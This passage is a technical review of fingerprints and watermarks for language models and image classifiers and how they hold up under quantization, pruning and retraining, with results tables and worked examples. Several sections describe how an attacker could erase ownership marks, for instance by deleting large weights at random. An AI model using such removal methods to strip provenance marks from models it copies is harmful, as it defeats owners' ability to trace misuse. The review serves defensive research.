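EverTracer uses memorised news articles instead of planted replies. The owner trains the model on 100 ordinary articles and later checks whether a suspect model has memorised them. For each article, the owner replaces some of the words, measures how much less probability the suspect model assigns to the altered versions than to the original, and subtracts the corresponding drop for a reference model trained on similar articles. A large remaining drop suggests memorisation. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, which would give memorised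 articles low scores.) The check requires the suspect model's probabilities, which some services don't reveal.

Xu and colleagues define EverTracer's success rate as the share of the 100 articles that score above a threshold, set so that at most 5% of unseen articles exceed it. They also report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training article scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

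PROSE, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *The Shape of Ownership*, looks at how a model arranges its conclusions. In mathematics, for example, the planted structure might be a particular relation between a calculation and its result. The wording can vary, because the owner converts each conclusion into a graph of who or what does what before comparing it with the secret structures. Unmarked models showed a planted structure in at most an estimated 2.95% of answers. To keep the false-match rate below one in a thousand, Sun and colleagues set the threshold at

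100 × 0.0295 + √(50 × ln 1000) ≈ 21.5, rounded up to 22.

This is cautious, because 10 matches out of 100 would already satisfy the same false-match rate if the answers were independent. Compression could remove many of the structures in a marked model's answers before the model failed the test.

### Quantization

In Wang and colleagues' tests on four language models with 6 to 8 billion weights, FPEdit's average success rate was 100% before quantization, 99.8% at 8 bits and 99.5% at 4 bits. Instructional Fingerprinting fell from 93.8% to 90.3% at 4 bits. ProFlingo, which changes no weights and instead finds prompts that already produce odd replies, fell from 73.6% to 61.6%. UTF, which trains a model to respond to rarely used tokens, rose from 89.5% to 100%. Quantization is unlikely to have strengthened UTF's fingerprint, so differences of several points in these averages may mean little.

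Hong and colleagues tested six fingerprints with GPTQ. The table gives success rates before quantization and at 4 bits. CTCC spreads its trigger over several turns of a conversation, and iSeal trains the model to decode text from a secret encoder. The "topic watermark" biases the model's word choice only in a chosen subject or language.

| Fingerprint | Llama3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
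| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Scalable Fingerprinting | 88.2% → 88.2% | 10.4% → 10.4% | 88.6% → 88.6% |
| CTCC | 100% → 100% | 62.1% → 41.1% | 100% → 100% |
| iSeal | 10% → 0% | 100% → 100% | 90% → 70% |
| Topic watermark | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| SimPrint | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

SimPrint kept between 96.9% and 100% of its individual fingerprint bits when models were quantized to 4 bits. The lowest figure, for Qwen3-8B, corresponds to 6 wrong answers out of 192. Changing the instructions at the start of the conversation produced about the same number of errors in that model, so quantization may have caused few of those 6 errors.

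There are reasons to doubt that rounding alone caused Instructional Fingerprinting's complete loss. The fingerprint fell to 0% on Qwen3-8B and Llama3.2-3B even at 8 bits, where rounding errors are very small. Yet on Llama3.2-3B it scored 100% after Hong and colleagues merged the marked model with another model given four times the weight. A fingerprint that survives such a merger should not disappear at 8 bits. A difference in software or prompt format might explain the result better. Wang and colleagues' score of 90.3% at 4 bits also suggests that quantization does not always erase the fingerprint.

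Another group's tests also did not fully reproduce FPEdit's strong results. Li and colleagues quantized three models with NF4 and tested two versions of MCEdit, one that calculates its edits much as FPEdit does and one that trains a separate network to produce them. They ran each prompt 50 times.

| Fingerprint | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPEdit | 97.6% → 82.8% | 80.0% → 67.0% | 99.6% → 15.0% |
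| MCEdit, calculated edits | 100% → 98.6% | 100% → 80.0% | 100% → 59.0% |
| MCEdit, trained network | 100% → 99.5% | 100% → 98.2% | 100% → 91.5% |

At 8 bits, FPEdit still scored 89.4% on Qwen3-8B, so most of the loss came between 8 and 4 bits. Two other editing methods also scored lower on this model after quantization. EditMark, which hides its mark in answers to mathematical questions, averaged 69.6% across the two precisions, compared with 99.4% before. PREE, which adds a prefix to each secret prompt, fell from 97.8% to 50.6%.

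Li and colleagues' version of FPEdit may have been weaker from the start. It worked for only 80% of prompts on Mistral-7B before compression, and they edited later layers than Wang and colleagues did. Still, the Qwen3-8B result is probably a real case of a useful model losing most of its fingerprint. Li and colleagues don't report the quantized model's accuracy alongside this figure, but 4-bit rounding usually leaves models of this size working well.

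They suggest that calculated edits are fragile because they concentrate the fingerprint in few weights. Concentration alone can't explain this, because SimPrint edits just one layer and lost almost nothing on the same model. The size of the edit may matter more. SimPrint multiplies its calculated change by between 5 and 10, and coarse rounding is most likely to disturb small edits. On Llama3-8B, a multiplier of 1 gave only 72.9% correct bits even without compression, while 5 gave 99.5%. A multiplier of 50 was too strong, and the score fell to 90.6% and the owner could not recover the name.

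SimPrint also has an easier task because its planted answer only has to outscore one alternative, while FPEdit's reply has to outscore every other word in the vocabulary. MCEdit benefits from accepting several replies. For one prompt on Llama-3.2-3B, the fourth reply accounted for nearly 40% of successes before 4-bit rounding and none afterwards, but the second rose to more than 40% and made up for the loss.

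PROSE passed its test in all 57 combinations of model and condition, including quantization and pruning. Each result is a single yes or no, so the fingerprint could have weakened considerably without failing. The same study counted Instructional Fingerprinting as detected if any one of its eight prompts worked, so a drop from eight working prompts to one would not change the result.

### Pruning with measurements of the model

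EverTracer's tests used LLM-Pruner, a structured pruning method that removes groups of connected weights. It can choose the groups at random, by size, or by a Taylor criterion, which uses gradients to estimate how much removing a group would harm the model's predictions. The L1 criterion measures a group's size as the sum of its weights' absolute values, and L2 as the square root of the sum of their squares.

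The table shows success rates on Llama-2-7B, with EverTracer's AUC in brackets. HashChain uses ordinary questions as secret prompts and assigns each an unrelated answer. Xu and colleagues measured the perplexities of Llama-2 on the PTB newspaper texts before testing the fingerprints.

| Pruning | Perplexity | EverTracer | HashChain | ProFlingo | Instructional Fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
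| None | 48.4 | 98% (0.99) | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Taylor, 20% | 65.9 | 72% (0.95) | 70% | 2% | 0% |
| Random, 20% | 73.5 | 27% (0.84) | 30% | 24% | 0% |
| L2, 5% | 92.5 | 16% (0.74) | 40% | 12% | 0% |
| L1, 5% | 99.3 | 13% (0.74) | 30% | 4% | 0% |

EverTracer's success rate was lower under pruning criteria that raised perplexity more. The Taylor criterion did the least harm to both the model and EverTracer. An attacker who wanted a good model would choose that criterion, and the fingerprint would probably remain. HashChain followed roughly the same pattern and scored higher than EverTracer under the three criteria other than Taylor.

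The exceptions are ProFlingo and Instructional Fingerprinting, which almost disappeared even under Taylor pruning. This counts as removal only if the model was still useful. All four pruned models exceed the perplexity limit of 60 that Zhang, Xu and Zheng set for Llama-2-7B on the same texts. But that limit is strict, since the original model already scores 48.4, and Xu and colleagues say an attacker might accept the loss.

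EverTracer's low success rates understate the remaining evidence. Under L1 pruning, 13 of the 100 articles passed, compared with about 5 expected for an unmarked model. If each article had an independent 5% chance of passing, 13 or more would pass only about once in 700 tries. The AUC of 0.74 is stronger evidence, because an unmarked model would score that high less than once in 100 million comparisons of 100 training articles with 100 unseen ones.

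HashChain's 30% under the same pruning, which is 3 correct answers to 10 secret questions, could also support an ownership claim. If an unmarked model had a 1% chance of giving each planted answer, it would get at least three right in only about one of every 9,000 such 10-question tests. Comparing 13% with 30% therefore doesn't show which fingerprint gives the owner stronger evidence.

### Why other pruning tests look better

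The other pruning studies mostly found higher success rates, but they give no measurements of the pruned models beside them.

| Fingerprint and test | Model | Pruning | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPEdit, own paper | Average of four | L1, 20% | 90.0% |
| FPEdit, Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | RIA, 40% | 7.6% |
| MCEdit, calculated edits | Qwen3-8B | RIA, 40% | 49.8% |
| MCEdit, trained network | Qwen3-8B | RIA, 40% | 100% |
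| SimPrint | Each of three | Random or Taylor, 20% | 100% |

RIA is a pruning method that, like Wanda, considers the inputs to each weight as well as its size.

Wang and colleagues found that FPEdit kept at least 99.5% of its replies up to 15% pruning and 90% at 20%, but their L1 test must have been much gentler than the one in *EverTracer*. The two tests can be compared using ProFlingo, which leaves the weights alone, so differences in planting can't affect the results. After Wang and colleagues' 20% pruning, ProFlingo's prompts had an average success rate of 62.8% on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Even if every prompt had worked on Mistral-7B, the rate on Llama-2-7B would have been at least 25.6%. In *EverTracer*, pruning only 5% with LLM-Pruner's L1 criterion reduced the rate on Llama-2-7B to 4%.

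Wang and colleagues describe their method both as sparsity, which usually means zeroing individual weights, and as structured pruning. They seem more likely to have zeroed individual weights. When structured pruning with LLM-Pruner removed 20% of Llama-2-7B by the L1 criterion, perplexity rose to 655, and a model that damaged would be unlikely to give the planted reply nine times out of ten.

Removing the smallest groups of weights can damage a model more than removing groups at random. At a 5% pruning rate, random pruning raised Llama-2's perplexity from 48.4 to 51.7, about half the level reached with the L1 criterion, which removes the smallest groups. It is therefore hard to judge how severe a test was from the criterion and pruning rate without also knowing the pruned model's quality.

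Hong and colleagues also used LLM-Pruner, but only on the feed-forward parts of layers 4 to 30. In Llama3-8B, these parts hold a little under 60% of the weights, so a 20% pruning rate removes about 12% of the model.

Even this limited pruning affected some of the other fingerprints. CTCC's success rate on Llama3-8B fell to 31.6% after 20% random pruning but stayed at 100% with the Taylor criterion. On Qwen3-8B, the topic watermark survived random pruning but failed completely under Taylor pruning at both 10% and 20%. Taylor pruning normally damages a model less than random pruning does, so this result is the opposite of what one would expect if fingerprints always failed along with the model. The watermark may have disappeared from a model that was still useful, but there is no measurement of the pruned model's performance to confirm this.

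Chance also affects random pruning. CTCC scored 25.3% on Qwen3-8B with 10% of the weights removed and 67.4% with 20% removed. More pruning is unlikely to have restored the fingerprint. The results come from single runs, so they depend on which groups the random pruning removed.

Instructional Fingerprinting did well in Wang and colleagues' tests, where they used the published models for two architectures and trained all the weights of the other two. Xu and colleagues instead added the fingerprint by training low-rank adapters and merging them into the model. They suggest that this may make the replies less durable, which could explain part of the difference at 5% pruning. The harsher pruning method probably explains some of it too.

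FPEdit's 7.6% on Qwen3-8B in Li and colleagues' test is harder to dismiss. Its success rate had already fallen to 48.8% at 30% pruning. Pruning methods that consider a weight's inputs can usually remove this many weights without ruining a language model, so the fingerprint may have failed while the model was still useful. But at 40% pruning, FPEdit's success rate was still 74.6% on Llama-3.2-3B and 63.6% on Mistral-7B. A different choice of layers or a stronger edit might have helped on Qwen3-8B.

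Accepting more replies helped MCEdit at the same pruning rate. On Llama-3.2-3B, the version with calculated edits scored 90% with five acceptable replies and 81.4% with one. The three unmarked models produced none of the acceptable replies, although accepting more of them could make false matches more likely, especially when they include plausible answers such as "TRANSFORMER" for a question about a model's architecture.

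**The scoring rule.** SimPrint shows how the same answers can fail one test and pass another. Hong and colleagues report whether the owner could recover the name after 10% and 20% pruning, where it always worked. At higher rates, they report only the share of correct bits:

| Model | Random, 20% | Random, 40% | Taylor, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 99.0% | 94.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.3% | 88.5% | 92.2% |
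| Llama3.2-3B | 97.9% | 81.8% | 96.9% |

Recovery is certain only with 8 or fewer wrong bits (at least 95.8% correct), and just two of the six results at 40% reach that level. The paper's claim that most of these scores are well above what decoding needs is therefore too optimistic. On Llama3.2-3B, random pruning left 35 wrong bits. If scattered evenly, they would spoil about 19 of the 24 bytes, more than the code can repair even if the owner knew which bytes were bad.

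The remaining 157 correct bits would still be overwhelming evidence in a simple count, because an unmarked model that matched each secret bit with a probability of one half would do that well less than once in 10^18 tries. An owner who counted matches could therefore prove far more than one who insisted on recovering the exact name. To rule out forgery, the owner would have to choose the counting rule, the secret questions and the labels in advance.

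When Hong and colleagues added SimPrint, average accuracy across nine tests fell by one or two percentage points. They attribute this to noise, but accuracy fell in 20 of the 27 combinations of model and test and rose in only one, so the fingerprint probably reduces accuracy slightly. They measured accuracy only before compression, so how much further it fell at 20% or 40% pruning is unknown. The published accuracy comparisons for FPEdit and MCEdit also measure the effect of adding the fingerprint, not of compression.

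Recovery training after pruning could also weaken the fingerprint. *EverTracer* tested further training on ordinary instructions, without pruning, and HashChain fell to 0% on all four models. EverTracer kept between 76% and 79% on Llama-2-7B with the same set of news articles as in the pruning test. HashChain's good results under pruning may therefore help little once the attacker retrains the model, while EverTracer would be more likely to survive.

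## Text watermarks stored in open model weights

A text watermark, unlike a trigger fingerprint, lets the owner test an article without access to the model that produced it. In published tests, 4-bit quantization and 50% pruning cause few missed detections for strong text watermarks but sometimes cause many for weaker ones.

### Distilling a token preference

The best-known text watermark is KGW, named after its first authors. At each step, the provider's software uses the previous token and a secret key to pick a "green" part of the vocabulary, typically a quarter of it, and raises the score of every green token. Adding 2 to a score multiplies the token's relative probability by e², or about 7.4. This would raise the green tokens' combined probability from 25% to 71%. The effect is smaller in practice because there is often only one plausible next word.

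To test a text, the owner counts its green tokens. A 200-token text written without the key should contain about 50, and 61 or more would occur less than 5% of the time. A marked text with 100 green tokens could lose over three-quarters of its excess above 50 and still be detected, so the detection rate can stay near 100% even when the watermark has weakened a lot.

*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) showed how to distil this preference into a model's weights. A copy of the model can train on text that the watermarked original has written, or it can learn to match the watermarked original's probabilities at every position by minimising

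L(θ) = Σ_t KL( f(p₀(· | x_<t)) ‖ p_θ(· | x_<t) )

Here p₀ gives the original model's next-token probabilities, f adds the watermark, and p_θ gives the copy's probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

Models learn strong, simple token preferences most easily. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *OpenMarkX* that when the green list depended on the two previous tokens, the distilled watermark had an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Another scheme, KTH, is harder to distil because it is subtler. At each position, it gives every token a secret random number ξ between 0 and 1 and picks the token with the highest ξ^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. Averaged over all possible keys, this leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

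### A random bias on every token

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) proposed a scheme in which the owner adds a secret random number to each token's score in the last layer. The numbers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation ε. At ε = 0.6, a number one standard deviation above average multiplies a token's probability by about 1.8 relative to that of a token with an average number.

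The owner scores a text by adding up the secret numbers of its T distinct tokens. Dividing by the typical size of that sum in unmarked text gives

Z = Σ Δ(token) / (ε√T)

where Δ is the secret number. Counting each token once keeps a common word such as "the" from dominating the score. Unmarked text averages zero. Marked text would average about ε√T if the model always had many equally good words to choose from, which is 6 for 100 distinct tokens at ε = 0.6.

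Christ and colleagues call the mark unremovable, based on a geometric proof. The n secret numbers form a vector of length about ε√n. Someone who knew its direction could cancel it with a change of the same length. A change in a random direction barely aligns with the mark, so it must be roughly √n times longer to cancel it. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, √n is about 224, although allowing for lucky guesses lowers the factor several-fold. They measure quality by distance from the original biases, so a change that large counts as ruining the model.

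The proof assumes that the attacker's best guess about the original biases is a bell curve centred on the marked ones. This assumption fails for models with no biases in the last layer, because the attacker knows that the original values were all zero. Xue and colleagues point out that these models include the standard versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral.

The guarantee for detection from text also assumes that the attacker changes only these biases, so it does not cover pruning or quantizing the rest of the model. It requires varied text as well. Christ and colleagues calculate that at ε = 0.3 their bound gives no useful guarantee for text with fewer than about 125 distinct tokens, and most of their test responses had fewer than 100.

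Another attack added random noise to the biases of OPT-6.7B. When the noise was as strong as the mark, detection stayed above 80% for ε of 0.6 or more. Noise five times as strong defeated the mark but reduced the text's quality score to nearly zero, compared with about 60 out of 100 for an unmarked model. The damaged model repeated itself, leaving too few distinct tokens for the detection test.

### Random noise in existing weights

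GaussMark avoids the removable layer. Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, add a secret set of small random numbers, ξ, to one existing weight matrix. For a text y that followed a prompt x, the owner then computes

ψ = ⟨ξ, g⟩ / (σ‖g‖), with g = ∇_θ log p_θ(y | x)

The gradient g measures how the text's probability would change if each weight in the original matrix rose slightly, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The marked model tends to produce text that the added noise made more likely, so the text's gradient tends to line up with ξ.

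Suppose the matrix has only two weights, σ is 0.01, the key is (0.02, −0.01) and the gradient is (3, −1). The products add up to 0.07, and dividing by 0.01 × √10 gives a score ψ of about 2.2. If the text is independent of the key, ψ follows a standard bell curve no matter who wrote the text, so a score at least this high would occur about 1.3% of the time. The false-positive rate can therefore be calculated exactly, without testing samples of human writing.

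The noise did little harm in Block and colleagues' tests. On school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.1% with the watermark and 63.0% without it, while Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-Mini scored slightly higher with it. The watermark was hardest to detect in Phi-3.5-Mini, whose text is more predictable.

Rounding errors should largely cancel out in this test, as they do in a signature.

### Llama-2-7B after compression

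Gloaguen and colleagues compared these watermarks on Llama-2-7B. They watermarked the model, compressed it, and had it continue 100 news articles for 200 tokens each. The table shows the share of texts detected at a 5% false-positive rate, followed by the median perplexity of the texts. HQQ chooses its rounding to fit the weights, without calibration data, and GBLM is a pruning method that also uses gradients.

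| Compression | Distilled KGW | Distilled KTH | GaussMark | Random bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% / 6.6 | 81% / 9.7 | 99% / 7.5 | 98% / 7.5 |
| GPTQ, 8 bits | 99% / 6.6 | 85% / 7.7 | 99% / 7.2 | 99% / 7.7 |
| INT8 | 99% / 6.5 | 76% / 7.1 | 96% / 7.9 | 99% / 8.0 |
| HQQ, 4 bits | 99% / 6.8 | 78% / 7.0 | 95% / 8.4 | 98% / 8.3 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 99% / 7.0 | 78% / 8.0 | 96% / 8.4 | 99% / 8.2 |
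| NF4 | 98% / 6.6 | 77% / 7.4 | 97% / 8.0 | 99% / 8.6 |
| Wanda, 20% | 99% / 10.0 | 88% / 11.1 | 98% / 8.0 | – |
| Wanda, 50% | 100% / 8.4 | 79% / 7.8 | 97% / 10.5 | – |
| GBLM, 20% | 99% / 9.3 | 85% / 9.9 | 98% / 7.6 | – |
| GBLM, 50% | 98% / 8.0 | 76% / 8.3 | 91% / 10.6 | – |
| SparseGPT, 20% | 100% / 10.1 | 86% / 13.2 | 98% / 8.6 | – |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 100% / 8.8 | 89% / 10.0 | 94% / 10.8 | – |

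The random-bias mark has no pruning results because the pruning software did not support the extra layer. Gloaguen and colleagues also tried distilling KGW into only the weights where later training seemed less likely to erase it. Detection for that version stayed between 96% and 100% under every form of compression tested.

Testing stopped at 4-bit quantization and 50% sparsity because the text became too poor beyond those limits. For KGW and GaussMark, the model seems to become useless before the watermark disappears, although nobody measured detection in models compressed past those limits.

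Their explanation is that these compression methods are designed to distort the model as little as possible, so they also preserve the watermark. This explanation fits text watermarks better than trigger fingerprints, because a token preference affects ordinary calibration text. It fits NF4 and INT8 less well, because they fix their grids in advance.

After 500 steps of full fine-tuning on general web text, detection of the distilled KGW watermark fell to 35%. Recovery training after structured pruning could well weaken the watermark similarly, even if the pruning itself did not.

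Each test used only 100 texts, so small differences could be due to chance. A measured rate of 81% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 72% to 88%, a range that covers nearly all the variation in the KTH column. GaussMark's fall from 99% to 91% is harder to attribute to chance, but it is the worst of 11 results. Gloaguen and colleagues also consider a 5% false-positive rate too high for practical use.

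The perplexity figures are a weak measure of the model's usefulness. They measure how predictable the generated text is to a different model, Llama-3-8B. For both distilled marks, all three pruning methods gave better (lower) perplexity at 50% sparsity than at 20%, but removing more weights is unlikely to have improved the writing. Repetitive text may partly explain the better scores. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) counts repeated three-token sequences separately because low perplexity can hide repetition.

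### Larger samples and stricter thresholds

Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, repeated the quantization tests with 500 texts and a 1% false-positive rate. Their own watermark changes the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. The change has three parts:

ΔW = G S P

P maps internal states so that passages with similar meanings are close together. S uses P's output to choose one of a fixed set of green lists, and G raises the scores of the tokens on that list. To test a text, the owner compares its probability under the watermarked and original models. The original weights must stay private because anyone who had them could subtract the watermark.

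| Mark and model | Uncompressed | NF4 | INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp, Llama-2-7B | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenStamp, Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Distilled KGW, Llama-2-7B | 98.6% | 97.6% | 98.8% |
| Distilled KGW, Mistral-7B | 99.0% | 100% | 99.4% |
| GaussMark, Llama-2-7B | 84.6% | 85.4% | 84.2% |
| GaussMark, Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 73.6% | 70.4% |
| Random bias, Llama-2-7B | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
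| Random bias, Mistral-7B | 99.6% | 99.0% | 99.5% |

GaussMark is the most informative case because its detection rate could have fallen substantially, but it fell by at most about four points. The results for OpenStamp and the random bias may be weak evidence of how rounding affects the mark itself, because both marks are in the output layer, which quantized models often keep at higher precision, as the GGUF versions of Bielik do. Bakshi and colleagues did not report pruning tests.

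Xue and colleagues report less reassuring results from a newer model, Llama-3-8B, with 5,000 texts per test. Their own method, OpenMark, trains the model and the detector together, so the detector looks for the pattern the model has actually learned. It also trains the model to resist weight changes that would erase the mark. The table gives detection at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Compression | Distilled KTH | Distilled KGW | OpenMark |
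|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 83% | 92% |
| INT8 | 45% | 73% | 77% |
| GPTQ, 8 bits | 42% | 79% | 86% |
| HQQ, 4 bits | 29% | 83% | 91% |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 36% | 74% | 79% |
| Wanda, 50% | 35% | 66% | 84% |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 50% | 74% | 89% |

With 5,000 texts, sampling error is less than one point, so most of these losses are real. The number of bits does not explain them, since INT8 lowered KGW detection by ten points and 4-bit HQQ did not lower it. The stricter threshold does not fully account for the contrast with Llama-2-7B, because at a 5% false-positive rate 4-bit HQQ still reduced KTH detection from 78% to 54%, compared with a fall from 81% to 78% in the earlier study. The different model or the way each group trained the mark may be responsible. Scharff and colleagues distilled KTH into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and detected about 90% of texts at a 1% false-positive rate, so the mark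 is not always weak on newer models, but they did not test compression.

Whether KTH's fall from 54% to 29% amounts to removal depends on whether the owner wants to identify individual articles or a copy of the model. The model probably still worked, since the perplexity of its text rose only from 5.0 to 6.1, and the owner would miss most of the individual articles it wrote. An owner who suspects that a service is running a copy can instead test many texts. If 29 out of 100 tested positive, that would be overwhelming evidence, because an unmarked model would produce 10 or more positives less than once in ten million tries, assuming that false alarms are independent.

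## Watermarks designed to survive compression

Model owners try to make watermarks survive compression by adding extra bits, storing the mark in weights that pruning will keep, writing the mark after quantization, or training the model so that damage to the mark also damages the model. These designs mostly pass the compression tests in the papers that propose them, but several are easy to defeat in some other way, and one may make the model harder to compress.

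### Repairing wrong bits

An error-correcting code adds spare bits to a message so that the owner can recover it even if some bits are wrong. The simplest code repeats each bit, for example three times, and the owner takes a majority vote of the copies. If compression flips one bit in ten at random, the vote is wrong only when at least two of the three copies flip, which happens 2.8% of the time. With three copies of each bit, a layer with room for 256 bits can hold a message of only 85 bits.

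Better codes need fewer extra bits. A BCH code, a common type, can fit a 239-bit message into 255 bits and correct any two errors. That would have been enough for the two errors that Uchida and colleagues found after 80% magnitude pruning. Correcting more errors within the same 255 bits shortens the message, to 131 bits for 18 errors and 63 bits for 30. Spreading a bit over many weights also makes it more robust but shortens the message, as *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network* explains.

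An owner who only wants to prove ownership doesn't need an error-correcting code, because they already know the signature and can count the matching bits. A 256-bit signature can have 89 errors and still be convincing. A code helps when the owner has to read a message they don't know in advance, such as which customer's copy leaked, because a few uncorrected errors could point to the wrong customer.

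### A code in which small weights mean zero

Yasui, Tanaka and colleagues (2022) argue in *Coded DNN Watermark* that codes for repairing lost symbols don't suit marks in individual weights, because pruning can delete more than half of the weights. They instead use a *constant-weight code*, in which every codeword has the same number of ones. Kuribayashi, Yasui and colleagues (2021) first described this idea in *Immunization of Pruning Attack in DNN Watermarking Using Constant Weight Code*. Large weights represent ones and small weights represent zeros, so magnitude pruning keeps the ones and makes the zeros easier to distinguish.

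The owner uses a secret key to choose L weights, α of which will stand for ones. There are C(L,α) ways to place the ones, so the message can have k bits if 2^k ≤ C(L,α). For example, there are ten ways to place two ones in five positions, which is enough for a three-bit message, which needs eight.

To encode the number 5, the owner labels the positions 0 to 4 and works backwards from position 4. At each position, they calculate C(position, ones left to place). If the number left to encode is at least that large, they write a one and subtract the calculated value from the number. Otherwise they write a zero.

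| Position | Ones left to place | C(position, ones left) | Number left to encode | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The codeword, read from position 0, is 00110. To decode it, the owner adds C(2,1) = 2 for the first 1, at position 2, and C(3,2) = 3 for the second 1, at position 3, which gives 5 again.

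The owner then adjusts the chosen weights during training so that those representing ones have an absolute value of at least T₁, and those representing zeros have an absolute value no greater than a lower threshold, T₀. In this example, T₁ is 0.030 and T₀ is 0.015.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight before marking | 0.004 | −0.020 | 0.011 | −0.034 | 0.009 |
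| Weight after marking | 0.004 | −0.015 | 0.030 | −0.034 | 0.009 |
| After pruning below 0.025 | 0 | 0 | 0.030 | −0.034 | 0 |

The owner reads the two largest weights as ones, so the codeword is still 00110. If pruning instead removed everything below 0.032, only the weight at position 3 would remain. The second one could then be in any of the other four positions, and the message could be 3, 4 or 5. (The fourth possibility, 9, is outside the range.)

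The owner can choose T₁ based on the pruning rate the watermark needs to survive. If the weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, surviving 95% pruning requires a T₁ of 1.96σ. If they are spread evenly between −U and U, it requires a T₁ of 0.95U.

This method again reduces capacity. Encoding a 128-bit message takes 533 weights if the codeword has 22 ones, or 1,757 weights if it has 16. The longer code has fewer large weights for an attacker to find. Both codes use a tiny fraction of the weights in the layers tested, which had 2 million weights in a VGG16 image classifier and 13 million in a ResNet50. Watermarking made no clear difference to either classifier's accuracy at sorting pictures of flowers into 17 types.

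Yasui and colleagues chose T₁ so that the watermark would survive 97.6% pruning in VGG16 and 92.6% in ResNet50. They tested ten messages with each of four codes. All the messages were intact at 97% pruning in VGG16 and 92% in ResNet50, and all were lost when pruning increased by one percentage point. The failure is sudden because few weights exceed T₁ naturally. Marking therefore raises most of the weights that encode ones to exactly T₁, and pruning removes them almost all at once.

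Retraining the pruned classifiers for five rounds gave less consistent results. VGG16 lost only one message in 40 at 97% pruning, but ResNet50 lost between 60% and 90% of its messages at 92% pruning, depending on the code. Yasui and colleagues still conclude that the code guarantees robustness with or without retraining, which their ResNet50 results contradict. Pruning seemed to have little effect on ResNet50's accuracy, so the model may have lost its messages while remaining useful. The ownership evidence could be stronger than these figures suggest, because one misplaced symbol counts as a complete failure. An owner who knew the codeword could still show that most of the large weights were in the right places.

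Deleting weights at random works poorly against Uchida's signature, but it should work well against this design because the code cannot correct errors. If a codeword has 20 ones, deleting a random 10% of the layer would leave all 20 intact only 12% of the time. An attacker could also target the large weights, those above T₁. VGG16's marked layer should have about 51,000 of them, and zeroing 1,750 at random would give an even chance of hitting at least one of the 20. Those 1,750 weights are less than 0.1% of the layer, so the classifier would probably keep working.

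The mark in these experiments was in the last part of the network, which people often replace when they adapt a classifier to a new task. In *White Box Watermarking for Convolution Layers in Fine-Tuning Model*, Kuribayashi, Yasui and Malik (2023) therefore moved it into the convolutional layers. They report that 256-bit messages in three types of classifier survived pruning of up to 99% and a few rounds of retraining. This is surprising because, by their formula, only one of their four codes should survive 99% pruning, and the limits for the others are between 96% and 98%.

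### A message in the order of the channels

*Robust and Efficient Watermarking of Large Language Models Using Error Correction Codes* (Luan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) stores the message in the order of the weights, without changing their values. As with image classifiers, anyone can reorder the channels of a language model without changing what it computes. Each part of the model that allows this is a slot. Llama-3.2-1B has 33 slots, two in each of its 16 blocks and one for the embeddings.

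Marking a model takes three steps:

1. The owner turns a customer's number into one symbol per slot, using a Reed–Solomon code. This is the kind of code that SimPrint uses to protect an owner's name.
2. The owner converts each symbol into an ordering in which no channel keeps its original position.
3. The owner reorders the model's channels or attention heads accordingly.

To read the message, the owner compares the suspect model with the original. For each slot, the owner matches the channels of the two models to minimize the total distance between their weights. This matching gives the channel ordering, which identifies the symbol. The code then corrects errors in the recovered symbols.

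Using only some of the possible orderings makes tampering easy to notice. Four channels have 24 orderings, nine of which move every channel. If the code used three of those nine, a random reordering would look valid only one time in eight. Real slots have far more orderings, and for the 16 attention heads in Gemma-7B, a random reordering would look valid about once in 1.2 million tries.

The code can repair twice as many slots if the owner knows which ones are damaged. In Llama-3.2-1B, it can recover the message from any one intact slot if the owner knows that the other 32 are damaged, but it can repair only 16 if the damage goes undetected.

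Compression barely affects such a mark because it rarely makes one channel look like another. Luan and colleagues prove that the pairing is correct if no channel changes by more than half the distance between the two closest channels. If the weights are independent random numbers, that limit is about 71% of a channel's length, where length means the square root of its total squared weight. With the bell-curve weights and rounding grid used earlier to compare pruning with quantization, the changes would be:

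| Compression | Change, as a share of the channel's length |
|---|---|
| Rounding to 4 bits | 15% |
| 50% magnitude pruning | 27% |
| 70% magnitude pruning | 47% |
| Rounding to 2 bits | 80% |

Only 2-bit rounding exceeds the limit, and even then the wrong channels would typically be about twice as far away as the right one.

Luan and colleagues marked six language models with between 1 and 8 billion weights. They quantized them to 8 bits with a standard method and to 4, 3 and 2 bits with GPTQ, and pruned them to 50% and 70% sparsity with SparseGPT and Wanda. Every slot was intact in all 48 tests. Models of this size usually lose much of their quality at 2 bits or 70% sparsity, so the mark probably survives even after compression has made the model useless. Training on 100 million further tokens severely damaged the models but changed only one slot in one of them.

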